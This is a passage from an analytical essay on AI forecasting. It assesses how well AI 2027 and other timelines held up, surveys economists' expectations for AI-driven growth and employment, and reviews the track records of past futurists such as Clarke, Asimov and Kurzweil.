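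The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about 20 billion dollars, compared with a predicted 18 billion. Its valuation reached 500 billion dollars by October instead of June. The leading American companies were within about two months of one another, whereas in the scenario the fictional company OpenBrain led by three to nine months.

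The 65 percent also depends on how the graders combined the results. They averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, then across the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The graders, who were scoring their own forecast, sensibly rejected those higher figures because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

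In August the forecasters put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. By then they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and had replaced the single estimate of how much AI helps with research with separate estimates for public and internal models. Some of the change since February therefore comes from the change in metrics.

Even an honest grader's verdict depends on which version of the prediction they use. METR's time horizon (at 80 percent reliability) was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that fitted the story's dates, but at 0.66 times the pace of the graph the group had published, which contained an error. The forecast was almost exactly right by the first comparison and much too fast by the second.

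Predictions without numbers leave more room for interpretation. In the story, officials sideline "AI safety sympathizers" inside the leading company. FutureSearch counts the government's treatment of Anthropic as a parallel, but the Pentagon labelled the whole company a supply chain risk, about a year earlier than in the story, and a judge blocked the designation. A stricter grader could call that a miss. The update acknowledges that nobody can really measure how many details of a story were right.

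An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), reached a result similar to the self-grading. It found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. Because the scenario was published in April, this means progress ran at roughly 80 percent of the predicted pace. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions over eighteen months and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred.

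None of these grades tests the premise. In the story, the takeoff runs through 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to the middle of 2029, which is the range the graders reported before adjusting for slower growth in computing power. This calculation assumes that the takeoff will happen, only later. If automated research stalls for lack of experiments, even a perfect score for 2025 and 2026 would not have indicated that it would.

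The political predictions in *AI 2027* may turn out to be less accurate than the technical ones. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) checks Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, claim by claim and finds that the technical predictions held up and the political and cultural ones mostly did not. *AI 2027* shows some of the same pattern. In its scenario, China has brought its AI companies together under state direction by mid-2026, but the forecasters saw no sign of this in August.

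### Honest updating, or a date nobody knew?

An honest forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable, because a forecaster who expects to move a date earlier should move it at once. Lifland's medians for AGI moved steadily earlier between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly to the evidence. Since then, he and Kokotajlo have each moved their dates both earlier and later, publishing their reasons each time, as honest forecasters should. Tadepalli suspects that the wider field is still one-sided, with people responding more readily to signs of acceleration than to signs against it.

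The forecasts were honest, and the revisions were mostly reasonable responses to new evidence, but the date was never well constrained. Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later. In January 2026 he and Lifland, who had built the model together, were four years apart. The uplift method could not narrow the date to within two years without better knowledge of the present, and the model assigned a very low probability to what METR reported three months later. A planner who had built a schedule around any one of these medians would have had to redo it within the year.

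### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", just as the August dates assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters are trying to prevent the event they forecast, and in the same post they call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow down. AI Futures Project had published a plan for this in July and proposals for American regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

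If they succeed, their forecast will look wrong. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, and that a slowdown has a 10 percent chance of happening. The unconditional forecast is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 55 percent

If the forecast alarms enough officials to raise the chance of a slowdown to 50 percent, the figure becomes

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35 percent

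(All of these numbers are invented.) The conditional forecast has stayed at 60 percent, and nothing about the technology has changed. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they predict a wave of infections and it turns out small because people stay at home.

A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. A government that reads *AI 2027* and concludes that a rival will have superintelligence within two years might invest heavily in its own AI companies and relax their safety rules, much as the governments in the story do.

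The condition is reasonable, but it also gives the forecasters an excuse, because any delay at a large company after November 2026 could count as the slowdown that voided the forecast. A slowdown would also make the comparison with FutureSearch less clear. FutureSearch's later date already allowed for government intervention, so a pause could make the dissenters look right without showing that they understood the technology better.

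Evidence from before a slowdown still counts, which limits the damage. If AI's contribution to research had already levelled off by then, the slowdown would not excuse the forecast's failure. Lifland and colleagues could limit the damage further by stating now how long a halt, and at how many of the leading companies, would be "substantial" enough to cancel their prediction for 2027.

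## What follows if the premise comes true

In *AI 2027*, AI does most of the economy's work by about 2029. A finance ministry that accepted this date would still have to work out how such AI would affect growth, wages and jobs. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). They differ partly because the forecasters expect different AI and partly because they expect different effects from the same AI. Better forecasts of the technology would not reduce the second kind of disagreement.

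### What the economists expect

Karger and colleagues designed a survey to tell the two apart. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey, which also covered six policy proposals, took eight hours on average. Only about one in forty of the experts they contacted made the final sample. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. The team therefore reweighted the economists' answers for experience and region, but this changed the results little.

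Respondents read three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. The last column gives the average probability economists assigned to each.

| Scenario | Software | Other mental work | Robots | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance jobs that take a person one day | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
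| Moderate | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Largely automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Do dishes as fast as people; robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Better than every freelance engineer | Years of research in months or days; better than all paralegals and clerks | Help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. It did not have to be in use, because the scenarios describe what AI can do and leave respondents to judge its *diffusion*, or spread into actual use.

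Each respondent then forecast the economy unconditionally and again on the assumption that a particular scenario had come true. These are the medians for annual growth in the United States:

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
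| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

On the economists' figures, an extra percentage point of growth each year would make the American economy 25 percent larger in 2050 in the rapid scenario than in their unconditional forecast. But growth averaged about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, so the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms every paralegal in the country, has growth something like that of the post-war boom.

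The economists expected larger changes in work. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. Their median forecast for 2050 was 58.3 percent without assuming any scenario and 55 percent in the rapid scenario. They expected a fall to 59.2 percent even in the slow scenario, largely because the population is ageing, so much of the decline has nothing to do with AI. The gap between the slow and rapid scenarios comes to roughly 10 million jobs. The economists were also very unsure. In the rapid scenario, their typical 80 percent interval for 2050 ran from 45.5 to 61 percent for participation and from 1 to 7 percent for growth, as Karger and colleagues report in their summary.

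It may seem odd that economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress and still forecast growth close to the old trend. The arithmetic is consistent, though. Their medians for 2025–29 were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 in the moderate and 3.3 in the rapid, and weighting these by the probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5 percent

If the economists had expected 15 percent growth in the rapid scenario, the same probabilities would have given an overall forecast of about 4.1 percent, though averaging medians is only approximate. Their forecast stays near the trend because they think even very capable AI would change growth slowly.

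Their most common reason was that new technology spreads slowly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. Many also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected American workers to use generative AI for only 24 percent of their working hours in 2030.

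### Where the disagreement lies

The law of total variance, which split the grid planner's uncertainty in two, can also separate people's disagreements from their own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts and split the variance first by scenario (rapid, or slow and moderate combined) and then by forecaster. For growth in 2025–29 the four parts are:

| Source of variance | Share |
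|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement among economists about the scenarios' probabilities | 0.3% |

About 95 percent of the variance therefore lies within the scenarios rather than between them. Learning today whether the rapid scenario will come true would, on average, remove only about 5 percent of an official's uncertainty about growth to 2030. Disagreement about AI's effects also appears to be about fifty times as important as disagreement about its capabilities.

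In that last comparison, only 5.6 of the 16.1 points come from the rapid scenario. The other 10.5 come from the slow and moderate scenarios, where economists may be disagreeing about trade or immigration as much as about AI. But 5.6 is still far more than 0.3, so the result holds even when counting only the rapid scenario.

A bigger problem is that the 0.3 percent depends on how much the economists think the rapid scenario matters. The amount of variance due to disagreement about capability is

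Var(p) × (μ₁ − μ₀)²

where p is an economist's probability for the rapid scenario, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the group's average growth forecasts with and without it. The published results imply that μ₁ and μ₀ are about 1 percentage point apart and that p has a standard deviation of about 0.08. The product is about 0.006, a tiny part of the total variance of 2.23.

Now suppose the same economists kept their probabilities but expected growth of 15 percent in the rapid scenario, 13 points more than without it. The product would rise to

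0.08² × 13² ≈ 1.1

which is three times the variance that now comes from disagreement about effects (0.36). The ranking would reverse although nobody had changed their mind about AI progress. So the 0.3 percent is no sign that economists agree about the technology. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. They disagree about the chance of something that, on average, they expect to add only about a point to growth.

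The results for 2050 are even harder to interpret, because the scenarios stop in 2030. An economist who expects slow progress until 2030 and superhuman AI by 2040 will forecast much lower participation in 2050 than one who expects slow progress throughout. In the calculation, this difference falls under disagreement about economic effects, although it comes from disagreement about AI. Disagreement within scenarios makes up 39.7 percent of the variance for participation in 2050. Of that, 32.2 percentage points come from the slow and moderate scenarios, where forecasters can most easily differ about AI progress after 2030.

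Karger and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Each scenario combines mental work with robotics, so two people who assume "rapid" progress may have different AI in mind. They doubt this matters much, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, towards faster software and slower robots. They also showed respondents graphs of past growth and participation, which may have moved the forecasts closer to historical trends. People with the most extreme views of AI progress were probably under-represented, and the rapid scenario may understate what those people expect.

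### Different AI or different economics?

The survey contradicts *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), which compared published studies and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" (quoted by Karger and colleagues). On this view, economists who predict small effects mostly do so because they assume weak AI, and would predict large effects if they assumed the AI that the companies expect to build.

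The best-known small estimate fits his argument well. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated how much AI would raise productivity over ten years. He assumed that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks, that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those, and that they would save 27 percent of the labour cost of each. Labour is a little over half of total cost (0.57 reproduces his published result), so the gain is

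0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7 percent

or about 0.07 percent a year. Less than 5 percent of tasks change hands in this calculation. It may be a good estimate for the AI of 2024, but anyone who cites it as evidence that AI doing *most* cognitive work would barely affect growth has misunderstood it.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use similar arithmetic to reach a far wider range of results. Their three scenarios for the United States at the start of 2030 are:

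| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Resulting gain in overall productivity | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

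The modest scenario gives the same productivity gain as Acemoglu's calculation, and the extreme one gives about nineteen times as much. Nearly all of that difference comes from the first three rows. This supports Cunningham, but the second row is mainly about firms, and how widely they use a capable system depends on their managers, customers and regulators as well as on the AI.

The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the paper, and some of the paper's inputs come from data on how people use the company's model, Claude. A company that sells AI has an interest in readers believing that AI could make the economy grow by 15 percent a year. In the paper's defence, it states all its inputs so that others can change them, and its extreme scenario includes an outcome that does little to promote AI, with nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed. Korinek and colleagues attach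 no probabilities to the scenarios, so the 15 percent is not a forecast.

It is also the growth rate for only the last and fastest year. GDP grows by an average of about 8 percent a year from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 in the extreme scenario, and by 3.7 percent in the substantial one. The surveyed economists' forecast of 3.3 percent under rapid progress covers the same five years. They therefore expected slightly less growth from AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks than Korinek and colleagues get from AI that firms use for 12 percent of tasks.

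The economists may have had good reasons to expect slow diffusion, or they may never have fully imagined the scenario. Cunningham admits to something like the latter in *Taking AGI Literally* (2026). He writes that "things would go bananas" if computers could do everything people do, but that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would follow.

A second survey suggests that people's growth forecasts don't always follow from their beliefs about AI. In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, but not how fast the economy would grow. They then used their model to estimate growth from the answers. The median result was average growth of about 3.7 percent over 2025–29, whereas the public forecast 2.4 percent when asked directly in the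 earlier survey. Respondents to the earlier survey may have relied on the graphs of past growth, or the model may leave out obstacles that people sense. AI had also improved between the two surveys, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Even people who assume the same AI capabilities disagree about what would follow. Karger and colleagues asked AI experts about economic growth in 2045–49 if AI progress was rapid. A quarter expected 3.1 percent or less, and a quarter expected 10 percent or more. In *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debate what happens once AI can perform most cognitive work. Economists tend to be more cautious than AI researchers on this question.

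People who expect the same AI can still disagree widely about its effects, as Korinek and colleagues' model illustrates. When they kept the AI of the extreme scenario and changed only how readily investors supply more machines and data centres, GDP in 2030 ranged from 21 to 43 percent above its level without AI, and the average wage ranged from 9 percent lower to 30 percent higher. When they changed only how quickly wages adjust, unemployment among cognitive workers ranged from 2.6 to 24 percent, because firms that don't cut pay cut staff instead.

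Cunningham is thus mostly right about why published growth forecasts differ, and Karger and colleagues are right that forecasters who agreed about the AI would still disagree about its effects. For a ministry that wants to forecast unemployment or income tax revenue, assumptions about the economy can matter as much as assumptions about the AI.

### Bottlenecks, diffusion and automated research

Most of the remaining dispute about growth concerns what happens to the work that AI can't do. Suppose that building a house takes 500 hours of office work and 500 hours of work on site (these numbers are invented). AI then learns to do all the office work for almost nothing, and every office worker retrains as a builder. The same people can now build twice as many houses. Smarter AI won't raise output any further, because each house still needs 500 hours of work on site. Economists call this remaining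 work a *bottleneck*.

A doubling of output is still enormous, and its effect on annual growth depends on how long it takes:

| Time for output to double | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 14.9% |
| 10 years | 7.2% |
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 40 years | 1.7% |

The result would look like an ordinary boom if offices took forty years to adapt to AI, as factories did with electric motors, and like the extreme scenario if they took five. An economist who expects 3.5 percent growth and one who expects 15 percent could therefore agree about the AI, and even about the bottleneck, but disagree about how fast AI will spread. In either case, the boom would end once offices had adapted.

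Forecasts of *explosive growth* assume that AI removes the bottleneck too, for example by running robots that build houses and more robots. A standard equation for output is

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and A is the level of technology. Doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 32 percent (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32), because there are not enough people to run them. But if machines can do everything workers do, companies can build more "labour" as well. Doubling both K and L doubles output, which pays for more machines, and the returns no longer shrink. If AI also speeds up research, A rises faster as well, and growth can accelerate.

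Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth considers rates of around 30 percent a year on this basis. GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI, projects growth of 30 percent by 2035 under its default settings. It assumes a planner who invests whatever is best for the economy in the long run. According to Cunningham's notes on the model, this planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent about $450 billion on all capital investment that year. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he doesn't personally expect growth in the United States to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

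Erdil and Besiroglu, two leading advocates of the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, reviewed the arguments for it in 2024. They estimated that even if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour, the chance of explosive growth by 2100 is roughly 50 percent. They took seriously the possibility that regulation, physical limits or the difficulty of controlling such AI could prevent such growth.

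The biggest structural difference between the models is how they treat automated research. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, it raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because physical work such as experiments still slows research and new ideas take years to add up. The 15 percent growth therefore comes almost entirely from AI doing existing work, without the feedback loop that *AI 2027* depends on. Korinek and colleagues left out some ways in which research could speed up automation, and say their figure for research is probably a lower bound. Someone who believes in the loop could accept the rest of their model and still expect growth to keep rising after 2030.

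### The scenarios against late 2026

Events have already tested part of the survey. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects totaling over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

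In October 2025, as the survey began, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By July 2026 the record was 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of one-day freelance software jobs by the end of 2030. The best agents now match professionals on 41 percent of projects that average three times that length, and METR's time horizon for software tasks has passed three working days. The average may be slightly misleading, since a few very long projects can raise it while AI succeeds mainly on the short ones. Even so, AI has very probably reached the software part of the slow scenario, four years early. The moderate scenario requires AI to handle almost all five-day jobs, and 41 percent is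 well short of that.

The 38.6 percent probability that the economists gave to slow progress now looks too high as a forecast of what AI can do at a computer. It could still prove reasonable for the scenario as a whole, because the index doesn't test robots, and none of the three scenarios describes a world with excellent software but clumsy robots. Governments planning for office work or care homes would want separate probabilities for software and robots, which the survey can't provide.

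Faster progress has not brought economists closer to the AI companies' growth forecasts. Another panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, twice the main sample's median, but expected growth of only 3.0 percent over 2025–29 if it happened, compared with 3.3 percent in the main sample. The two groups contained different people, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but it fits Karger and colleagues' view that beliefs about AI and beliefs about its effects can change independently.

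The effects are much harder to check. One American study found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall but no strong link to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Weak effects in 2026 would be only weak evidence against the extreme scenario, because Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios start from the same point in the middle of that year and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

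## How past futurists' predictions turned out

Nobody can check a forecast of the economy in 2050 for another 24 years, so researchers have studied old forecasts to judge how useful such forecasts are. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed forecasts made at least ten years ahead for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much from them.

Many past predictions are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer counts. Another from that year was that reliable weather forecasts would come into use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how often a reliable forecast could be wrong. Precise predictions can also be hard to grade. One from 1967 put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Researchers who tried to check it found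 two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15.

Even a clear hit or miss reveals little about the forecaster. Hardly any forecasters stated probabilities, so their calibration usually can't be checked. There is rarely a baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same year, to show how hard the questions were. The forecasters also had little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most famous exercises ever went back to grade them. Tournaments that score probabilities avoid most of these problems, but they have mainly covered shorter periods.

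### Hit rates from 14 to 89 percent

The best-known of the old forecasting exercises is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright published ratings by eight experts, who scored each innovation from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. Muehlhauser (2017) reports that about 45 percent met this standard. Satellite broadcasts to homes and business use of computers did best, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

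A hit rate of 45 percent could be respectable for bold predictions, but Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true, though he admits the wording is ambiguous. If they gave each innovation a 90 percent chance, their average Brier score was

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

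They would have scored 0.25 by answering 50 percent to everything.

Military forecasters seem to have done much better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1. A forecast scored 1 if the technology existed anywhere in the world as a tested system, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. The average was 0.76. By looser measures, 81 percent of the forecasts were at least half right, and 89 percent pointed to a line of research that was still active and promising. Kott and Perconti (2025) repeated the result for NATO in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, putting accuracy at "76% or better".

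Kott and Perconti both worked for the Army Research Laboratory, which benefits when long-range research looks worthwhile. A bigger problem is that they dropped the vaguest statements and removed the caveats from others, so a writer who thought a weapon possible if research went well received credit for predicting it outright. Some forecasts also contradict one another. One writer expected electromagnetic guns on aircraft by 2020 and another expected none on the ground or in the air, so one of the two was almost bound to be right. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that nobody predicted, which may be the ones that matter most to an army.

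Kott and Perconti contrast their result of 76 percent with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who found that 38 to 39 percent of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones. Fye and colleagues allowed a margin of error equal to 30 percent of the forecast's length, so a 20-year forecast failed if the technology arrived more than six years early or late. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a weapon was available by 2020, however early it had come. Much of the gap between 14 and 76 percent may therefore reflect the difference between predicting when a technology will arrive and predicting whether it will.

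Fye and colleagues studied what makes forecasts accurate, and Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up by Mullins that covered at least 400 forecasts of ten years or more. The follow-up graded every forecast as if it named the year in which something would first happen. This produced some strange verdicts, and Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. Even without this flaw, comparing methods in old forecasts is risky. People choose to extend a trend line when they have a good one, so the method may look accurate because the questions were easy.

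### "Fine" or poor?

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* started a lively dispute over how accurate past futurists were. Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics often replied that nobody can foresee such things, so he asked the research group Arb to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Arb graded only predictions from their nonfiction, although they were famous for their fiction.

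The table shows results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky left out ambiguous cases and near misses, but the last column counts them as wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Stricter hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

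Karnofsky was impressed by the predictions of Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that people in 2014 would use the screen of a phone for "studying documents and photographs". He thought Clarke's predictions were solid and Heinlein's were bad. He argued that if novelists could do this well with little effort, people should take today's much more careful forecasts of transformative AI seriously.

The software engineer Dan Luu graded a different group, the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and found their record dismal. Patrick Dixon was right 10 percent of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7 percent and Michio Kaku 3 percent. Most of the others were too vague to score or had too few predictions that had come due. Luu blames their habit of applying one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to fields they knew only superficially. People with deep knowledge of a field did better. The programmer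 Steve Yegge made nine predictions, mostly about the software industry over the next five to ten years, and got about half right. Luu picked these better forecasters from memory, though, and admits that this could bias the comparison.

The gap is partly due to Luu counting near misses as misses. Clarke wrote in 1986 that by 2019 AI would be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities". Arb scored this as ambiguous or a near miss, so Karnofsky's percentage excludes it, whereas Luu would either count it as wrong or refuse to grade it. But the table shows that counting near misses as misses would lower Asimov's rate by at most nine points.

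A more important choice is what to accept as a prediction. In the early 1960s Clarke wrote that "we may one day have machines" that assemble solid objects from atoms upwards. Arb counted this as a correct prediction of 3D printing. Luu doesn't grade statements that something *may* happen, because they can't turn out false. Arb also gave Clarke full marks for saying that people should start worrying about the values of military robots, while noting that this was "almost too vague to mean anything". If a third of Asimov's hits were of this kind, and all his near misses counted as wrong, his rate would fall to 15 out of 58, or 26 percent. (The third is invented.)

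That is still far above Kurzweil's 7 percent, and the rest of the gap comes mainly from grading different people. Luu concedes that the three novelists did significantly better than the listed futurists even after a stricter count. The results also depend on the graders' judgement. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model regrade one of Asimov's articles. Its grades matched Arb's on 7 of 10 predictions and were generally harsher.

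A raw hit rate also depends on how bold the predictions are. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets when Luu wrote, mostly by betting against extreme claims. This shows good judgement about which bets to take, but as Luu points out, betting this way would never predict a big change until it was already very likely. Karnofsky tried to account for difficulty by having Arb rate it, but only 25 of the 458 predictions in the table were difficult, purely technological and tied to a definite date, as a forecast of AI by 2030 is. Of those 25, eleven were right, seven were wrong and seven were unclear.

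Karnofsky is right that these results don't show long-range prediction to be hopeless. His argument that careful AI forecasters should do better than casual novelists is weaker. Luu replies that stating probabilities and writing long reports help only if the numbers come from real knowledge of the subject. In one report Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI could range from 34 to 88 percent depending on how much cheaper computing became after 2025. Hundreds of pages of analysis therefore depended on one rough guess about computing prices, which Luu says came from someone who was not an expert on computer chips.

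### Dates for thinking machines

People arguing about AI cite Kurzweil's record more often than any other futurist's, and published scores for its accuracy range from 3 to 86 percent. The highest comes from his business partner Peter Diamandis, who counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu graded the list Diamandis had cited and judged 4 of the 59 ratable predictions correct.

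Volunteers have also graded the predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. According to Karnofsky, those for 2009 were true or weakly true about as often as they were false or weakly false. Those for 2019 did much worse, with 52 percent plainly false. Luu objects to how the organiser combined the ratings for 2019. The 12 percent reported as "true" is a share of all ratings, but volunteers could skip predictions, so those with more ratings count for more. Averaging the ratings for each prediction leaves only 3 of 105 clearly true.

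Luu is right about the flaw, but the 3 percent figure is too harsh to take literally. Averaging the volunteers' ratings pulls them towards the middle, so a single dissenting volunteer can keep a prediction out of the top category. Averaging also lowers the share of clearly false predictions from 52 to 30 percent.

Dated predictions of human-level AI go back to the 1950s, well before Kurzweil's. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of them. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates were much like non-experts'. This suggests that many of the dates reflected how far ahead people like to look rather than what they knew about AI. *AI 2027*, which forecast AGI within a few years, at least departs from that pattern.

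Some of the dates that past futurists predicted can now be checked. Clarke's predictions from the early 1960s come from the timetable in his book *Profiles of the Future*, as a user named tinerj copied it out on a pilots' forum.

| Prediction | Due | As of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translating machines (Clarke, early 1960s) | 1970 | About forty years too early |
| Machines can do any work a person can (Herbert Simon, 1965) | 1985 | Far too early |
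| A machine far more intelligent than any person (I. J. Good, 1965) | 2000 | Too early |
| A computer beats the best human chess player (Kurzweil, 1990) | 2000 | About right (it happened in 1997) |
| Phones translate conversations (Kurzweil) | Early 2000s | More than ten years too early |
| Computers that program computers (Clarke, 1986) | 2019 | A few years too early |
| Human-level AI (Kurzweil, 1999) | 2029 | Not yet due, and no longer eccentric |
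| Machine intelligence exceeds ours (Clarke, early 1960s) | 2080 | Probably too late |

In 2022, Arb scored Clarke's prediction about computers that program computers as wrong. AI agents in METR's tests now complete software tasks that take people more than a working day, so Arb would probably have to change its verdict to "right, but late". Clarke's related prediction that thousands of programmers would have to retrain is harder to judge.

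Most of these dates were too early. The repeated failures show that confidence in a particular date has usually been misplaced, but they are a weaker reason to dismiss current forecasts than sceptics often suppose. If a technology arrives in 2040, everyone who predicted an earlier date will have been wrong, however good the method of the person who said 2040. Past failures therefore can't show that the technology will never come, and we can infer little from them about forecasters who rely on evidence that Simon and Good didn't have.

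The overall pattern fits the impression given in *Futurism's Track Record*, an earlier short post, that futurists have been better than educated opinion at foreseeing what would be technically possible, often too optimistic about dates, and poor at predicting social consequences or what people would buy. In 1998, for instance, Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper, but he concluded that households would have a great many of them by 2005, when people wanted mobile phones instead. A finance ministry should worry about this kind of mistake even if it trusts the AI companies' dates.

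Forecasting just one year ahead is not easy either. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded 69 predictions it had made between 2018 and 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent if each partial hit counts as half.

### Many predictions, one premise

All these percentages count each prediction separately, but predictions that share a premise tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a futurist makes 20 predictions that depend on cheap spaceflight, and there is an even chance that launches become cheap. Suppose also that each prediction has an 80 percent chance of coming true if they do and a 10 percent chance if they don't. The futurist should expect an average of 9 hits, but the actual result will probably be close to 16 or close to 2. Someone who scores 16 may be no more skilled than someone who scores 2, because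 most of the difference comes from whether launches became cheap.

Statisticians can say how much information such a record holds. The number of independent predictions that would be equally informative about the futurist's average hit rate is

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

where n is the number of predictions and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. With p for the chance of the premise, a and b for the chance of a hit with and without it, and q for the overall chance of a hit,

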